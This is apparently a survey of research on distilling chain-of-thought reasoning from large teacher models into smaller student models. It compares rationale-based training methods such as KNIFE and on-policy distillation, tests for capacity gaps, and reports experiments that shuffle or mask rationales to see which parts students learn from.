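Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, tested how many rationales a student needs per question. Their teacher was GPT-3 and their student was OPT-1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the student scored 60.2% after training on answers alone, 50.0% when the teacher's most likely rationale for each question was added, and 67.0% with 30 sampled rationales per question. On QuaRel, a set of questions about how quantities such as friction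 and speed affect each other, the three scores were 59.0%, 71.2% and 83.8%. Increasing the number of rationales from 30 to 50 made little difference.

Li and colleagues call sampling many chains "paramount", which is too strong for CommonsenseQA, where the student scored 68.2% with one chain and 67.0% with 30. But Ho and colleagues found a similar benefit from sampling many chains in arithmetic, where using 64 rationales per question raised their MultiArith score from 33.3% to 53.3%. Which chains are kept seems to matter little. When Li and colleagues cut their collection down at random, the student did about as well as when they selected chains for variety or high probability.

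These results, all for students with the right answers in their training data, show how uneven the early gains were:

| Experiment | Student | Test | Answers alone | With rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | GPT-3, 6.7B | MultiArith | 15.0 | 33.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | GPT-3, 6.7B | CommonsenseQA | 76.2 | 56.8 |
| Magister and colleagues | T5, 11B | GSM8K | 8.1 | 22.0 |
| Magister and colleagues | T5, 11B | StrategyQA | 68.1 | 67.2 |
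| Hsieh and colleagues | T5, 0.22B | ANLI | 43.6 | 49.6 |
| Li and colleagues | OPT, 1.3B | QuaRel | 59.0 | 83.8 |

### Long reasoning traces

The rationales in these experiments were mostly a few sentences long. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write thousands of words, in which they try an approach, reconsider it and start again. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning six open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 examples of up to 32,768 tokens each. The method was still sequence-level distillation. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reports that these students outperformed small models it trained directly with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems.

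Very small students have benefited less from long traces. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained three students of roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on teachers blended in varying proportions from a long-reasoning model and a short-answer one. In 41 of 54 combinations, the student did worse on math problems than before this training. Kim and colleagues wanted to study the students' weights, and they used small add-on adapters and at most 2,261 problems, while DeepSeek had several hundred times as many examples, so better results may well be possible.

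### On-policy distillation

A student model trained on its teacher's texts only practices continuing the teacher's steps. In use, it has to continue its own, and an early mistake can put it in a position that never came up in training. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by having the student write the training texts. At each token, training moves the student's next-token probabilities toward the teacher's.

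The usual measure of the distance between them is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p_S and p_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities, then at each position

reverse KL = Σ p_S(v) × log [p_S(v) / p_T(v)]

where v runs over every possible next token, and both probabilities depend on the question and on what the student has written so far. The loss adds this up over all positions and averages over the student's attempts:

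loss = average over student texts [Σ over positions of reverse KL]

Suppose the student is working on the problem about Jesse's carpet and has written "11 × 15 =". Suppose also that it gives "165" a probability of 0.6 and "155" a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.98 and 0.02. Using natural logarithms, the reverse KL is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.98) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.02), or about 0.90. It would be zero if the two models gave the same probabilities.

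Adding up tens of thousands of tokens at every position is expensive. One can restrict the sum to the tokens that the student thinks most likely, as *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) does with the top 16. According to *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026), the most common version looks only at the token that the student actually wrote. That token then earns a reward, which *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives as

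reward = log [p_T(token) / p_S(token)]

In the example, writing "165" earns a reward of about 0.5 and writing "155" earns about −3.0. The student therefore learns which step went wrong. If only the final answer were rewarded, it would learn only that it had made a mistake somewhere.

Forward KL swaps the two models' roles. It penalizes the student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, while reverse KL penalizes it for writing tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. According to *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), when a student is too small to match its teacher fully, forward KL makes it spread its probability over everything the teacher might write, but reverse KL lets it concentrate on one option. If a teacher can solve a problem in two ways, a student trained with reverse KL may learn only one of them.

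The divergence can be chosen independently of the source of the text. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best divergence depended on the task, and they used forward KL for their main results on GSM8K. Their teacher was a 3-billion-parameter T5, and their students had 77 to 800 million parameters. On arithmetic, the students improved 1.9 times as much as they did with earlier distillation methods. Agarwal and colleagues had first given the students ordinary fine-tuning, because a teacher can give useful feedback only on attempts of reasonable quality.

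On-policy distillation has since become common. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers report using it or a similar method. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab reports in *On-Policy Distillation* that it matched Qwen3's results on reasoning tests for a fraction of what reinforcement learning would cost.

The method needs access to the teacher's probabilities, which rules out many commercial models as teachers. The loss also has no term for whether the final answer is right. If the student writes "155" by mistake, the teacher scores the next steps as a continuation of that mistake, and might well favor "139" as the result of subtracting 16. A later section covers evidence that students can also come to rely less on the information in their prompts.

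### What counts as a transfer gain

The size of a gain depends on the comparison. On CommonsenseQA, Ho and colleagues' student did 37 points better than the same model prompted to think step by step, and 19 points worse than the same model fine-tuned on answers alone. Only the second figure says anything about the rationales. Fine-tuning on questions like those in the test teaches a model the expected format and the habits of the dataset, whether or not there are rationales. A label-only student, trained on the same questions and answers with the rationales removed, shows how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. (If the rationales do help, it remains to be seen whether the student uses their logic, which researchers have tested by shuffling the steps.)

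Papers don't always make clear what they are comparing. Magister and colleagues report a score of 8.1% on GSM8K for a T5 that they describe as fine-tuned on answers in their account of the experiment, but as not fine-tuned in the caption to their results. The first description is more likely to be correct, since they also list the size of the model's training set.

When the teacher supplies the answers as well, the fair comparison is with a student trained on the teacher's answers alone, including the wrong ones. Li and colleagues made this comparison in a version of their experiment with only a handful of human-labeled questions. On CommonsenseQA, the student trained with rationales scored 64.7%, against 62.7% for the one trained without. But the first student's score came from a majority vote over 30 chains per test question, an advantage that has little to do with what it learned. With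 a single chain, it scored 60.2%. On OpenBookQA, a single chain gave 44.4%, against 59.8% from answers alone. Without voting, the rationales helped only on QuaRel.

Differences in training budget can mislead researchers in the same way. Thirty chains per question also means 30 times as many training texts, so some of the benefit may come from longer training. Kajitsuka and colleagues traced one published result to such a difference. Earlier researchers had reported that small students learned more from a mixture of rationales from a strong and a weak teacher than from the strong teacher's alone, but the students trained on the mixture had received a tenth as many parameter updates. When Kajitsuka and colleagues gave both groups the same number of updates, the strong teacher's rationales worked as well as the mixture or better. Training was making the students worse in this experiment, so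 fewer updates had helped.

Distillation can make a student worse, which is easy to miss without the student's score beforehand. This hardly mattered in the early experiments. OPT-1.3B scored 2.8% on OpenBookQA before training, when guessing would have given 25%, so almost any training would have helped. Today's small models have usually learned a good deal of reasoning already and can lose it. On an object-counting task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 82% before distillation and between 40% and 56% after Kajitsuka and colleagues trained it on rationales from four different teachers.

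### Is the strongest teacher the best one?

Researchers have reported that a student model can learn less from a teacher model that is too far ahead of it, a finding called the capacity gap. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small models often did better when trained on short rationales, or on those of a smaller teacher. The effect was stronger in models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions and weaker in those that specialized in math.

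If this holds generally, anyone training a small model has to try several teachers. Kajitsuka and colleagues reran the math experiments from that paper and added the students' scores before distillation. Most students scored lower after distillation, whichever teacher they learned from, so the original comparison had mostly shown which teacher lowered scores less.

They also objected to how the earlier researchers had selected the training data. Those researchers had kept only the problems that both teachers solved, so that they could compare the quality of the rationales on equal terms. This is sensible for a comparison, but it discards the hard problems that only the stronger teacher can solve, and nobody training a model for actual use would do that.

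For a fairer test, Kajitsuka and colleagues chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning problems, on which teachers outscored students by more than 30 points on average. They kept every rationale that ended in a right answer. Averaging their published scores over the 15 tasks gives the following percentages, where both teachers and students are Qwen2.5 models (the scores before distillation come from all the questions, the others from a held-out portion):

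| Student | Before distillation | After learning from the 14B teacher | After learning from the 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.3 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
| 1.5B | 34.9 | 67.2 | 69.6 |
| 3B | 48.0 | 74.6 | 76.8 |
| 7B | 66.9 | 78.4 | 80.2 |

Here distillation clearly helps, and the larger teacher is better for every student except the smallest. Averaged over the four students, the larger teacher leads by 68.0 to 67.5. When Kajitsuka and colleagues put back the old filter on training problems, that alone reversed the order, with 64.3 for the larger teacher and 65.7 for the smaller.

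They advise checking first that distillation helps at all, and then choosing the stronger teacher if it is much stronger. The evidence for the second part comes mainly from two tasks, closing brackets in the right order and sorting words. On the bracket task, the larger teacher solved 90 training problems and the smaller one solved 49, and the larger teacher's students scored 18.5 points higher on average. When the students were trained only on problems both teachers had solved, the average difference shrank to 3.25 points. So the stronger teacher helped mostly by providing more examples, and its rationales were not much better to learn from.

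The capacity gap still occurs, though. By Kajitsuka and colleagues' criterion, it appeared in 8 of the 11 tasks where distillation reliably helped, and the 0.5B student in the table scored 4.4 points higher with the smaller teacher. The gap appeared in only 2 of 10 tasks when they compared a teacher that writes short rationales with one that writes long ones, and there the smallest student did better with the long rationales, by 49.1% to 46.9%. Most of these results come from single training runs with about 100 test questions per task, so small differences mean little.

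Kajitsuka and colleagues compared their students with the same models before distillation, but not with students trained on answers alone. Some of these tasks have answers in an unusual format, which a model could learn from the answers alone. The rationales' contribution to the 0.5B student's rise from 23.3% to 49.7% is therefore unknown.

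## Transferring rationale knowledge without making the student write rationales

Learning to write rationales can make a small model less accurate. On OpenBookQA, Chan and colleagues found that T5-Base, with 220 million parameters, scored 57.9% after training on answers alone, 55.5% when it learned to write a rationale before the answer, and 53.9% when it learned to write one afterward. Writing a rationale also takes time on every question. The alternative is for the model to read rationales only during training and answer new questions directly.

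### Adding the rationale to the input

The obvious method is to append each rationale to its question during training (IR→O). No rationale is available at test time, so the model gets only the question, and accuracy usually falls. T5-Base fell to 53.7% on OpenBookQA and to 50.0%, chance level, on the yes/no questions of StrategyQA. On ECQA, a version of CommonsenseQA with new human-written rationales, it fell from 62.0% to 41.0%.

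Chan and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to a shift in the input, since every training example contained a rationale and none of the test questions did. The model may also have learned to find the answer in the rationale instead of using the question, which is all it has at test time. When they trained T5-Base to answer ECQA from the rationale alone, it got 97.7% right, so learning to use the question as well would have gained it little. On OpenBookQA, where the rationale alone gave only 58.5%, adding rationales to the training input hurt performance much less.

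Omitting the rationale from a random share of the training inputs mostly fixes this, because the model then also trains on questions alone. T5-Base trained this way scored 58.3% on OpenBookQA, about the same as with no rationales.

The method sometimes helps. In 2019, Rajani and colleagues added human rationales to the training inputs of BERT, an early Google language model, and its score on CommonsenseQA rose from 63.8% to 65.5%, a gain of about 16 correct answers on the 950 test questions. Supplying machine-written explanations in both training and testing raised the score to 72.6%, but this requires a model to write an explanation for every new question.

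People still use the method. In *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026*, Karki, Kafle and Ghimire (2026) sorted chat messages from the game World of Tanks into six categories, from harmless to extremist. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote rationales for 5,000 training messages. They appended these to the input of a small classifier during training, but afterwards the classifier received only the messages. It scored 0.588 on macro F1, a measure that gives rare categories as much weight as common ones, against 0.551 for a simpler model trained on the same messages. However, they also added two other training techniques, which they concede may account for more of the gain than the rationales.

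There is a further problem that they don't discuss. Each rationale names the message's category, so during training the classifier could read off the label. The rare categories also received a disproportionate share of the rationales, which made the mere presence of one a clue. (They cite Hsieh and colleagues as their precedent, but that student learned to produce rationales and never received them as input.)

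### How KNIFE moves the rationale into the question

KNIFE avoids the shift in the input by giving the rationale only to the teacher. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, the question is whether fog is most likely in a marsh, a tundra, the plains or a desert, and the rationale is "fog is formed by water vapor condensing in the air."

T5 consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes a hidden state for each input token, which can incorporate information from every other input token. The decoder draws on these states through cross-attention to score the possible answers. KNIFE averages the log probabilities of each answer's tokens and picks the answer with the highest average.

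The teacher learns to answer correctly from the question and rationale together, so its encoder produces states for the tokens of both. The student has no states to match against the rationale's. If those states held the useful information, the student would never get it.

Chan and colleagues solve this with a mask that hides the rationale's states from the teacher's decoder. The encoder still processes the rationale, but the decoder receives only the states of the question's tokens. For "water vapor" to help the teacher choose the marsh, the encoder has to carry that information into the states of words such as "fog" and "marsh". Training the teacher on right answers reinforces this. The mask had little effect on accuracy when T5-Base was given rationales on OpenBookQA, where it scored 73.8% with the mask and 73.4% without it.

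The student then learns to produce the same states from the question alone. For a question with n tokens, the encoder loss is

encoder loss = (1/n) × Σ over question tokens of MSE(student's state, teacher's state)

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between two lists of numbers. If a state had only two numbers, and the teacher's were 0.8 and 0.2 while the student's were 0.5 and 0.6, the error would be (0.09 + 0.16)/2, or 0.125. The decoder loss does the same for the tokens of the answer options, where m is the number of tokens in all the options together:

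decoder loss = (1/m) × Σ over options, Σ over option tokens of MSE(student's state, teacher's state)

The total loss is the sum of the two losses and covers only the top layers of the encoder and decoder. It has no term for the correct answer, so the student learns about answers only through the teacher. The student imitates the teacher's hidden states and, when the two models are the same size, starts from the teacher's parameters. Adding the usual answer loss lowered T5-Base's score on OpenBookQA from 61.5% to 60.4%.

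Chan and colleagues assume that a large set of rationales, taken together, contains knowledge that carries over to new questions. Matching the states for one question about fog would be of little use by itself.

### What KNIFE gains

These are average accuracies over three training runs, all with human-written rationales. In each row the teacher and student are the same size.

| Model and test | Answers alone | Rationale in every training input | Rationale in some training inputs | KNIFE |
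|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, OpenBookQA | 57.9 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 61.5 |
| T5-Large, OpenBookQA | 65.6 | 61.3 | 65.7 | 68.7 |
| T5-Base, StrategyQA | 59.1 | 50.0 | 55.9 | 60.5 |
| T5-Large, StrategyQA | 57.6 | 53.2 | 59.3 | 63.8 |

KNIFE was the only method using rationales that beat training on answers alone in all four cases, but its lead over the other methods was sometimes small or absent. On StrategyQA, T5-Large scored 63.7% both with KNIFE and when it learned to write a rationale before answering. With a tenth of the OpenBookQA training data, KNIFE scored 47.5%, while leaving out some of the pasted rationales gave 47.0%.

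The student also gains much less from the rationales than the teacher does. On OpenBookQA, the T5-Base teacher, given a rationale for each test question, scored 15.9 points higher than a model trained on answers alone, while the student gained 3.6 points. Some of the teacher's advantage could never transfer, because the people who wrote the rationales knew the answers.

To check whether the content of the rationales mattered, Chan and colleagues repeated the procedure twice, once replacing every token in the rationales with a random one and once shuffling the rationales among the questions. T5-Base students then scored 58.9% and 59.1% on OpenBookQA, so roughly one point of the 3.6-point gain came from something other than the content. On StrategyQA, both changes lowered accuracy, to 55.4% and 56.9%. Rationales written by GPT-NeoX worked as well as human ones on both datasets, even though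 GPT-NeoX itself scored only 33.8% on OpenBookQA when prompted to reason.

A larger teacher can help a student even without rationales, and this benefit can be mistaken for the effect of the rationales. With KNIFE, a T5-Base student taught by T5-Large reached 60.9% on OpenBookQA. When the same teacher was trained without rationales and the student matched its states in the same way, the student scored 58.3%. The rationales therefore added 2.7 points on OpenBookQA and only 1.0 on StrategyQA.

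The mask matters mainly for the encoder. With T5-Base as both teacher and student, removing the mask lowered the full method's score on OpenBookQA from 61.5% to 58.5%. Students that matched only the decoder's states scored 62.3% with the mask and 62.2% without it, slightly above the full method. Matching the decoder's states alone was therefore enough in this setting, but not when T5-Large taught T5-Base. That student scored 55.6%, compared with 60.9% with the full method.

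### When the rationale only repeats the answer

On ECQA, the student trained with KNIFE scored 56.1%, compared with 62.0% for the student trained on answers alone. Training the student to write rationales also hurt, giving 54.6% when the rationale came before the answer and 56.1% when it came after. Chan and colleagues attribute these results to ECQA's rationales. One question asks what a person might see at the scene of a brutal killing. The right answer is "bloody mess", and the rationale is only that such a mess has blood on it and that someone might see one at a killing. This defines the right answer and combines the question and answer into a statement, without giving a reason.

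The 97.7% score from rationales alone supports their diagnosis, and the design of KNIFE suggests why such rationales do harm. The mask carries over whatever helps the teacher answer. For the fog question, that is a fact about water vapor, which a student can learn to connect with fog. For the killing question, it may be only which option is right. The student would then have to reproduce a state that contains the answer, which it can't do without already knowing the answer. Chan and colleagues didn't examine the hidden states to check this. *CODI* (2025), a later method that also trains a student to match hidden states, guards against a similar problem. Its training data leave out the last step of each chain of thought, which produces the answer, because including it could give the teacher's states a shortcut.

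KNIFE also brought no real gain on QuaRTz, a set of questions about how one quantity affects another (68.4%, against 68.2% for answers alone). Chan and colleagues again blame the rationales, but less convincingly. Their example of a bad rationale is that faster objects have more kinetic energy, given for a question about an object slowing down. The answer follows from this general law, much as it did from the sentence about fog. They also left QuaRTz out of the rationale-only test.

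### Giving the teacher a whole reasoning trace

*Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) tried the same arrangement with much longer texts, using two copies of Qwen3-4B. The teacher received the problem and a complete reasoning trace, while the student received only the problem. The student learned by on-policy distillation instead of matching hidden states. Its score on GSM8K rose from 86% to about 92%, though it still wrote nearly 300 tokens per problem, which is enough for a short worked solution.

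On graph coloring, where the model must color the points of a network so that no two connected points share a color, the same training lowered accuracy from 29% to 12%, and the student now wrote only about 70 tokens. Kalwar and colleagues conclude that a model can't fully absorb the reasoning for this task and needs to write some of it out. Their own comparison makes that doubtful for the easier graphs, because a copy of the model fine-tuned on the teacher's finished colorings, without any reasoning, scored 88.7% on the same test with equally short answers. The conclusion has more support on harder graphs, where that copy scored only 11.4% and 26.2%.

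It is also uncertain whether the extra information the teacher sees is what helps the student. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), the teacher reasoned at length before answering and the student did not. Students improved by 16 to 23 points on new tests when the teacher saw only the problem, and by 6 to 11 points when it also saw the solution. Students can also pick up the wrong things from a teacher that sees the solution. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, some students referred to "the given solution" on test problems that came without one.

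### Putting explanations in the prompt

A model can also use rationales without further training if the prompt contains a few solved questions with explanations. Chan and colleagues cite *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* (Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) among the papers that found that explanations in a prompt can raise accuracy in certain situations.

In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) had a teacher model, LLaMA-65B, write explanations for a student, LLaMA-7B, on StrategyQA questions. Over five rounds, the teacher added ten explained examples to the student's prompt, and the student's accuracy on new questions rose from 55% to 61.6%. With the same number of unexplained examples it rose to 59%, so the explanations contributed less than half of the improvement. When the student wrote the explanations for its own examples, its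 accuracy fell with each round.

In another experiment, the teacher explained the same question that the student had to answer. A Flan-T5 student improved from 58% to 63% with a larger model's explanations, but a larger student got worse with a smaller model's. When the teacher explained only the 60% of questions where it expected its explanations to do the most harm, the student's accuracy fell to chance.

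Newer models benefit less from worked examples, at least in math. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5 models usually did as well or better on GSM8K and a harder set of math problems when the prompt had no examples, only an instruction to reason step by step. Part of the apparent benefit of examples had come from the scoring. Common test software took the last number in the output as the answer, but models without examples put theirs in a marked box, and examples showed them the expected format. With corrected scoring, examples still helped older or weaker models such as LLaMA2-7B. Replacing half the tokens in the examples with "XXX" made little difference to the strong models in most settings, so those models seem to make little use of the examples' content.

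### Whose explanations help, and whether faithful ones help more

In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) compared explanations from different sources on six tasks. Each prompt contained six examples drawn from questions the model had previously got wrong. The accuracies are averages over GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Mistral-7B.

| Task | Examples without explanations | With the model's own explanations | With human explanations | With GPT-4o-mini's explanations | "Step by step", no examples |
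|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 79.1 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 75.6 |
| e-SNLI | 72.4 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 59.1 |
| Spotting sarcasm | 58.7 | 55.6 | – | 80.1 | 75.2 |
| Logical expressions | 67.1 | 87.7 | – | 90.0 | 80.6 |
| Judging causes | 61.9 | 65.0 | – | 65.0 | 64.8 |
| GSM8K | 72.4 | 69.0 | – | 76.8 | 80.9 |

Dhaini and colleagues conclude that explanations often help, especially those from an external model, but their results vary by task. On ECQA and e-SNLI, the two tasks with human explanations, no source of explanations improved on plain examples by as much as one point. The large gains were in sarcasm and logic, where telling the model to reason step by step also helped a great deal. Since the prompts with explanations also ask the model to explain its own answer, some of the benefit may come from writing that explanation rather than from reading the ones provided.

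The content of the examples affects these models' accuracy. When Dhaini and colleagues paired each example with an explanation from another example in the same task, accuracy fell by 3.8 to 10.2 points on average, depending on who wrote the explanations. On GSM8K the drop was at most 4.8 points.

They also tested whether a model benefits more from its own explanations when these are more faithful, using two automatic measures of faithfulness. One rewrites an explanation to support a different option and checks whether the model's answer switches to that option. The other averages a similar check with tests of whether questions based on the explanation can be answered from it and whether the model detects when the explanation's key words are missing. For each measure, they filled the prompt with the highest-scoring explanations and, separately, with the lowest-scoring ones. The changes below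 are in percentage points, relative to explanations picked at random.

| Selection | Combined measure | Answer-switching measure |
|---|---|---|
| Most faithful | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| Least faithful | −3.5 | −4.1 |

The apparent modest advantage for faithfulness depends on a few extreme results. The +1.0 is an average over 24 pairings of model and task, one of which, Llama-70B on GSM8K, gained 35 points. Without it the average is −0.5. On the answer-switching measure, the least faithful explanations did terribly on GSM8K, but on the other five tasks they beat random ones by an average of 2.8 points, compared with only 1.1 for the most faithful. Dhaini and colleagues say the effect is neither uniform nor consistent. Their two measures classified roughly half of the explanations differently, partly because the combined measure counts only the top quarter as faithful.

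A more basic difficulty is that these explanations did not explain the models' own answers. Dhaini and colleagues had each model write new explanations for the right answers to questions it had got wrong. An explanation of an answer the model never gave can't be faithful in the usual sense, so the measures reflect how strongly the model responds to the text. In a separate test, they used the models' original explanations of their wrong answers, which were less helpful on average than those for the right answers.

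## Which parts of a rationale the student learns from

A student that gives better answers after training on rationales may have learned to reason like its teacher, or it may have learned something simpler, such as which ideas connect a question to its answer. Researchers can test this by damaging the rationales and checking whether the student still improves.

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) ran a series of these tests in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*. Their teacher was Mistral-7B-Instruct, and their students were the smaller models GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B. The teacher was given each question with its correct answer and wrote a short rationale. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster, the rationale begins "The answer is B because bodybuilders typically have more strength than nerds".

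### Shuffling the words

Wadhwa and colleagues trained some students to write the rationale before the answer and others to write it after. They then repeated both experiments with the tokens of each rationale in scrambled order. The scores are percentages:

| Student and test | No rationale | Before the answer | After the answer | Shuffled, before | Shuffled, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, CommonsenseQA | 63.1 | 67.2 | 70.9 | 34.6 | 69.6 |
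| GPT-2, OpenBookQA | 60.2 | 69.7 | 70.3 | 41.6 | 70.2 |
| GPT-2, QuaRel | 59.1 | 66.3 | 71.0 | 32.9 | 70.6 |
| Phi-1.5, CommonsenseQA | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.6 | 19.4 | 72.2 |
| Phi-1.5, OpenBookQA | 56.8 | 63.5 | 72.5 | 38.8 | 69.5 |
| Phi-1.5, QuaRel | 76.8 | 80.0 | 81.4 | 45.3 | 81.0 |
| Gemma-2B, CommonsenseQA | 68.5 | 70.6 | 72.6 | 25.8 | 71.1 |
| Gemma-2B, OpenBookQA | 58.2 | 65.9 | 68.9 | 35.2 | 67.3 |
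| Gemma-2B, QuaRel | 73.4 | 74.9 | 78.2 | 20.5 | 76.5 |

Intact rationales helped every student on every test, and they always helped more when they came after the answer. A student trained that way can stop as soon as it has answered, so the benefit must come from the changes training made to its parameters. With prompting, by contrast, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning written after the answer was no better than no reasoning at all.

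(GPT-2's scores without rationales on OpenBookQA and QuaRel are almost identical to those that Li and colleagues had reported for a different student, OPT-1.3B. If this is more than a coincidence, GPT-2's gains on those tests may not be a like-for-like comparison. The other two students improved as well, though.)

Shuffling the words of a rationale that followed the answer lowered the score in all nine cases, but by at most 3 points. Word order may therefore carry a little information, but most of the rationale's benefit remained. Shuffling a rationale that came before the answer lowered scores far more. On QuaRel, where each question has two options, all three students scored below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that they often failed to give a usable answer.

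Comparing the two positions does not cleanly test reasoning before answering. In the baseball example, the rationale's fourth word gives the answer, so a student that writes the rationale first still has to choose B before mentioning strength. The teacher could write this way because it had already been given the answer. Other answer-conditioned chains have the same problem.

### Which words are enough

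Wadhwa and colleagues got similar results when they masked a random share of each rationale's tokens, replacing them with a blank marker. Masking up to about 20% of the tokens made little difference, whether the rationale came before or after the answer. When it came before, accuracy fell quickly once 40% of the tokens were masked, and at 60% the students did worse than with no rationale. With heavy masking, they often wrote blank markers until they reached the length limit. When the rationale came after the answer, some benefit remained until more than 60% of the tokens were masked. Beyond that, the students matched those trained on answers alone.

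Wadhwa and colleagues then looked for the words that mattered most, using a method called integrated gradients on a GPT-2 model that wrote its rationale first:

importance of token i = (x_i − b_i) × average over k = 1, …, p of [∂f/∂x_i at b + (k/p)(x − b)]

Here x stands for the vectors that represent the text, b for a neutral text such as all zeros, and f for the model's score for the answer. The calculation moves from b to x in p small steps and averages how strongly token i affects the score across those steps.

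The rationales averaged about 36 tokens, and Wadhwa and colleagues kept the 15 most important. For the baseball question, this left "B because body builders more strength translate throw baseball faster". They also paid people to pick up to 15 words from each rationale on QuaRel, and they tried 15 words with meanings similar to the answer's, taken from a general word list. These are the QuaRel scores:

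| Text after the answer | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 76.8 | 73.4 |
| Full rationale | 71.0 | 81.4 | 78.2 |
| 15 most important tokens | 71.3 | 82.7 | 79.0 |
| The same tokens, shuffled | 71.5 | 81.8 | 78.9 |
| Words picked by people | 67.1 | 78.4 | 74.8 |
| Words similar to the answer | 59.9 | 75.5 | 72.1 |

The student models learned as much from a jumbled list of 15 tokens as from a full explanation. Words that only resembled the answer did not help. The useful words seem to be ones like "strength", which in one example connects a bodybuilder to the speed of a ball. Tokens chosen by people helped less. People missed about 40% of the tokens that the gradient method selected, though the instructions they received may partly explain this.

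### Is it only the extra length?

A student that writes more tokens before answering also does more computation. To measure this effect, Wadhwa and colleagues put a fixed number of meaningless placeholder tokens before the answer. GPT-2 improved with up to about 11 placeholders, then leveled off and eventually got worse. It never did as well as with real rationales, so the extra computation cannot explain the whole benefit of rationales.

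They tested placeholders only before the answer, however, while rationales worked best after it. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) tested placeholders after the answer in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. They trained a 400-million-parameter model to judge whether prompts sent to a chatbot are safe, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. When the model also learned to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict, its accuracy rose from 78.7% to 82.7%. Replacing the reason with a sentence of the same length but no relevant content gave no improvement in accuracy over training on the verdict alone.

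The reasons helped more on unfamiliar material. On a collection of artificial prompts, many of them written to trick safety filters, accuracy rose from 55.7% to 69.0%. The share of harmless but alarming-looking prompts that the model flagged as unsafe fell from 66.0% to 29.1%.

When Alderete and colleagues trained all of the model's weights, rationales raised accuracy on the main test by only 1.3 points, which could be chance. The gain was larger with LoRA, but part of it may have come from compensating for a poorly chosen learning rate. In a companion model trained with LoRA, a better learning rate raised accuracy by 1.9 points without any rationales, and the researchers did not tune the rate for the model that wrote rationales.

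### Where the pattern breaks down

Putting the rationale after the answer doesn't always help. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, trained models on Chinese-language tasks such as sorting texts by topic. A 0.5-billion-parameter student averaged 73.4% when trained on answers alone, 68.1% with rationales after the answers and 61.3% with rationales before them.

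They blame the training loss, in which a long rationale counts for more than a one-word answer. When they computed separate losses for the answer and the rationale, much as Hsieh and colleagues had done, the student reached 77.0%. This may also explain why putting rationales after the answer worked for Wadhwa and colleagues and for Alderete and colleagues, whose rationales averaged only about 35 tokens.

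Training models to write a rationale before the answer also worked badly in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), where the task was to predict a patient's risk of dementia. Each model's score is the chance that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with dementia than to one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Models trained on answers alone averaged 0.734, and those trained to write a rationale first averaged about 0.60.

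In the tasks that Wadhwa and colleagues used, a rationale mostly supplies a connection, which a student can absorb during training and use without writing it out. Mathematics is different because each step of a calculation produces a number that the next step needs. Jesse's carpet from the earlier example requires 11 × 15 − 16 square feet. A student that first writes 165 only has to subtract 16, but one that must begin with the answer has to do the whole calculation internally, even if it learned in training to associate the problem with area.

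Wadhwa and colleagues' experiments show that rationales can help as extra training material even when the student writes no reasoning at test time. The experiments don't show that written steps are useless in general, and Ho and colleagues found gains from them in arithmetic.

### Do students learn when to think hard?

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) concludes that long reasoning traces mainly teach a way of working through problems, not facts, and that they can do so even if they contain errors. If so, a student should learn to put more work into the same kinds of problems as its teacher does.

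In January 2026, Hu, Peng and colleagues, in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, found the opposite. They gave models problems in arithmetic, logic and everyday causation and correlated the length of each model's reasoning with the time people had taken on the same problems. A high correlation means that a model writes more on problems that take people longer.

The average correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, the teacher, and 0.34 for six students trained on its traces. It was 0.53 for the instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which Hu and colleagues treat as the students before distillation. The distilled students distributed their effort less like humans than the instruction-tuned versions did, but their average accuracy was higher, at 90.0% against 85.7%.

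Hu and colleagues explain this with a "Linear Inflation Law", by which a student multiplies its usual length by about 2.44 however hard the problem is. Their own correlations count against this. They correlate the logarithm of the length, and multiplying every length by 2.44 only adds a constant to every logarithm:

log(2.44 × length) = log 2.44 + log length

Adding a constant leaves a correlation unchanged, so a student that followed the law exactly would have stayed at 0.53. The figure of 2.44 comes from each model's average length divided by its accuracy, so it gives little information about individual problems. The students must have changed how they distribute their effort as well as how much they write.

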